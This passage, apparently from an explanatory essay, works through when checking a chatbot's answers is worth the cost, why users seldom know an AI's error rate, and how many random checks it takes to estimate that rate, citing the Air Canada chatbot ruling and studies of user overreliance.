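A check's chance of finding an error matters as much as its cost. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure might take 50 cents' worth of time but catch only one error in ten. With a 10% error rate and $200 at stake, that check gains a net $1.50 on average, while the $5 check gains $11. In the CSIRO figures, reading the article instead of the explanation took about 20 seconds longer per answer, or 34 minutes per 100 answers, and caught about ten more errors. That is a little over three minutes per extra error caught, which is worthwhile for a table that doctors or courts will rely on.

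People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that they overrely on AI less when checking is made more worthwhile. This is a reason for designers to show the relevant passage next to an answer, which makes checking easier.

But users weigh only the consequences they bear themselves. Blanchard and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. Such rulings make the people best placed to check for errors bear more of the consequences.

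### Why users seldom know the error rate

To apply the rule, users need to know the AI's error rate, which most can only guess. A published test score is an average over other people's questions, and the error rate can be several times higher in one subject than in another. The rate also changes when a company updates its model or when the model answers without searching the web.

Experience is a poor guide to an AI's accuracy because a wrong answer that nobody catches feels the same as a right one. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, people ended up agreeing with 9 of ChatGPT's 13 wrong first answers. Outside a study, they might have remembered those nine as times it had helped. Jones and colleagues found that students adjusted to an adviser's accuracy only when they saw the correct answers. In daily life, people may learn the correct answer months later or never, and someone whose plan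 fails may not trace the failure to a chatbot.

A user could estimate the error rate by checking answers at random. Checking only those that look suspicious would miss the convincing errors. But it takes many checks to establish that an error rate is low. If she checks 20 answers and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that it is below the 3.1% threshold, she would need 95 correct answers in a row, even if her checks never missed an error. At $5 per check, that would cost $475.

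She often doesn't need to know the chatbot's exact error rate. If a mistake would cost $10,000, checking is worthwhile at any error rate a chatbot is likely to have, and if it would cost $10, checking is almost never worthwhile. She needs a good estimate mainly for decisions with stakes between those two.
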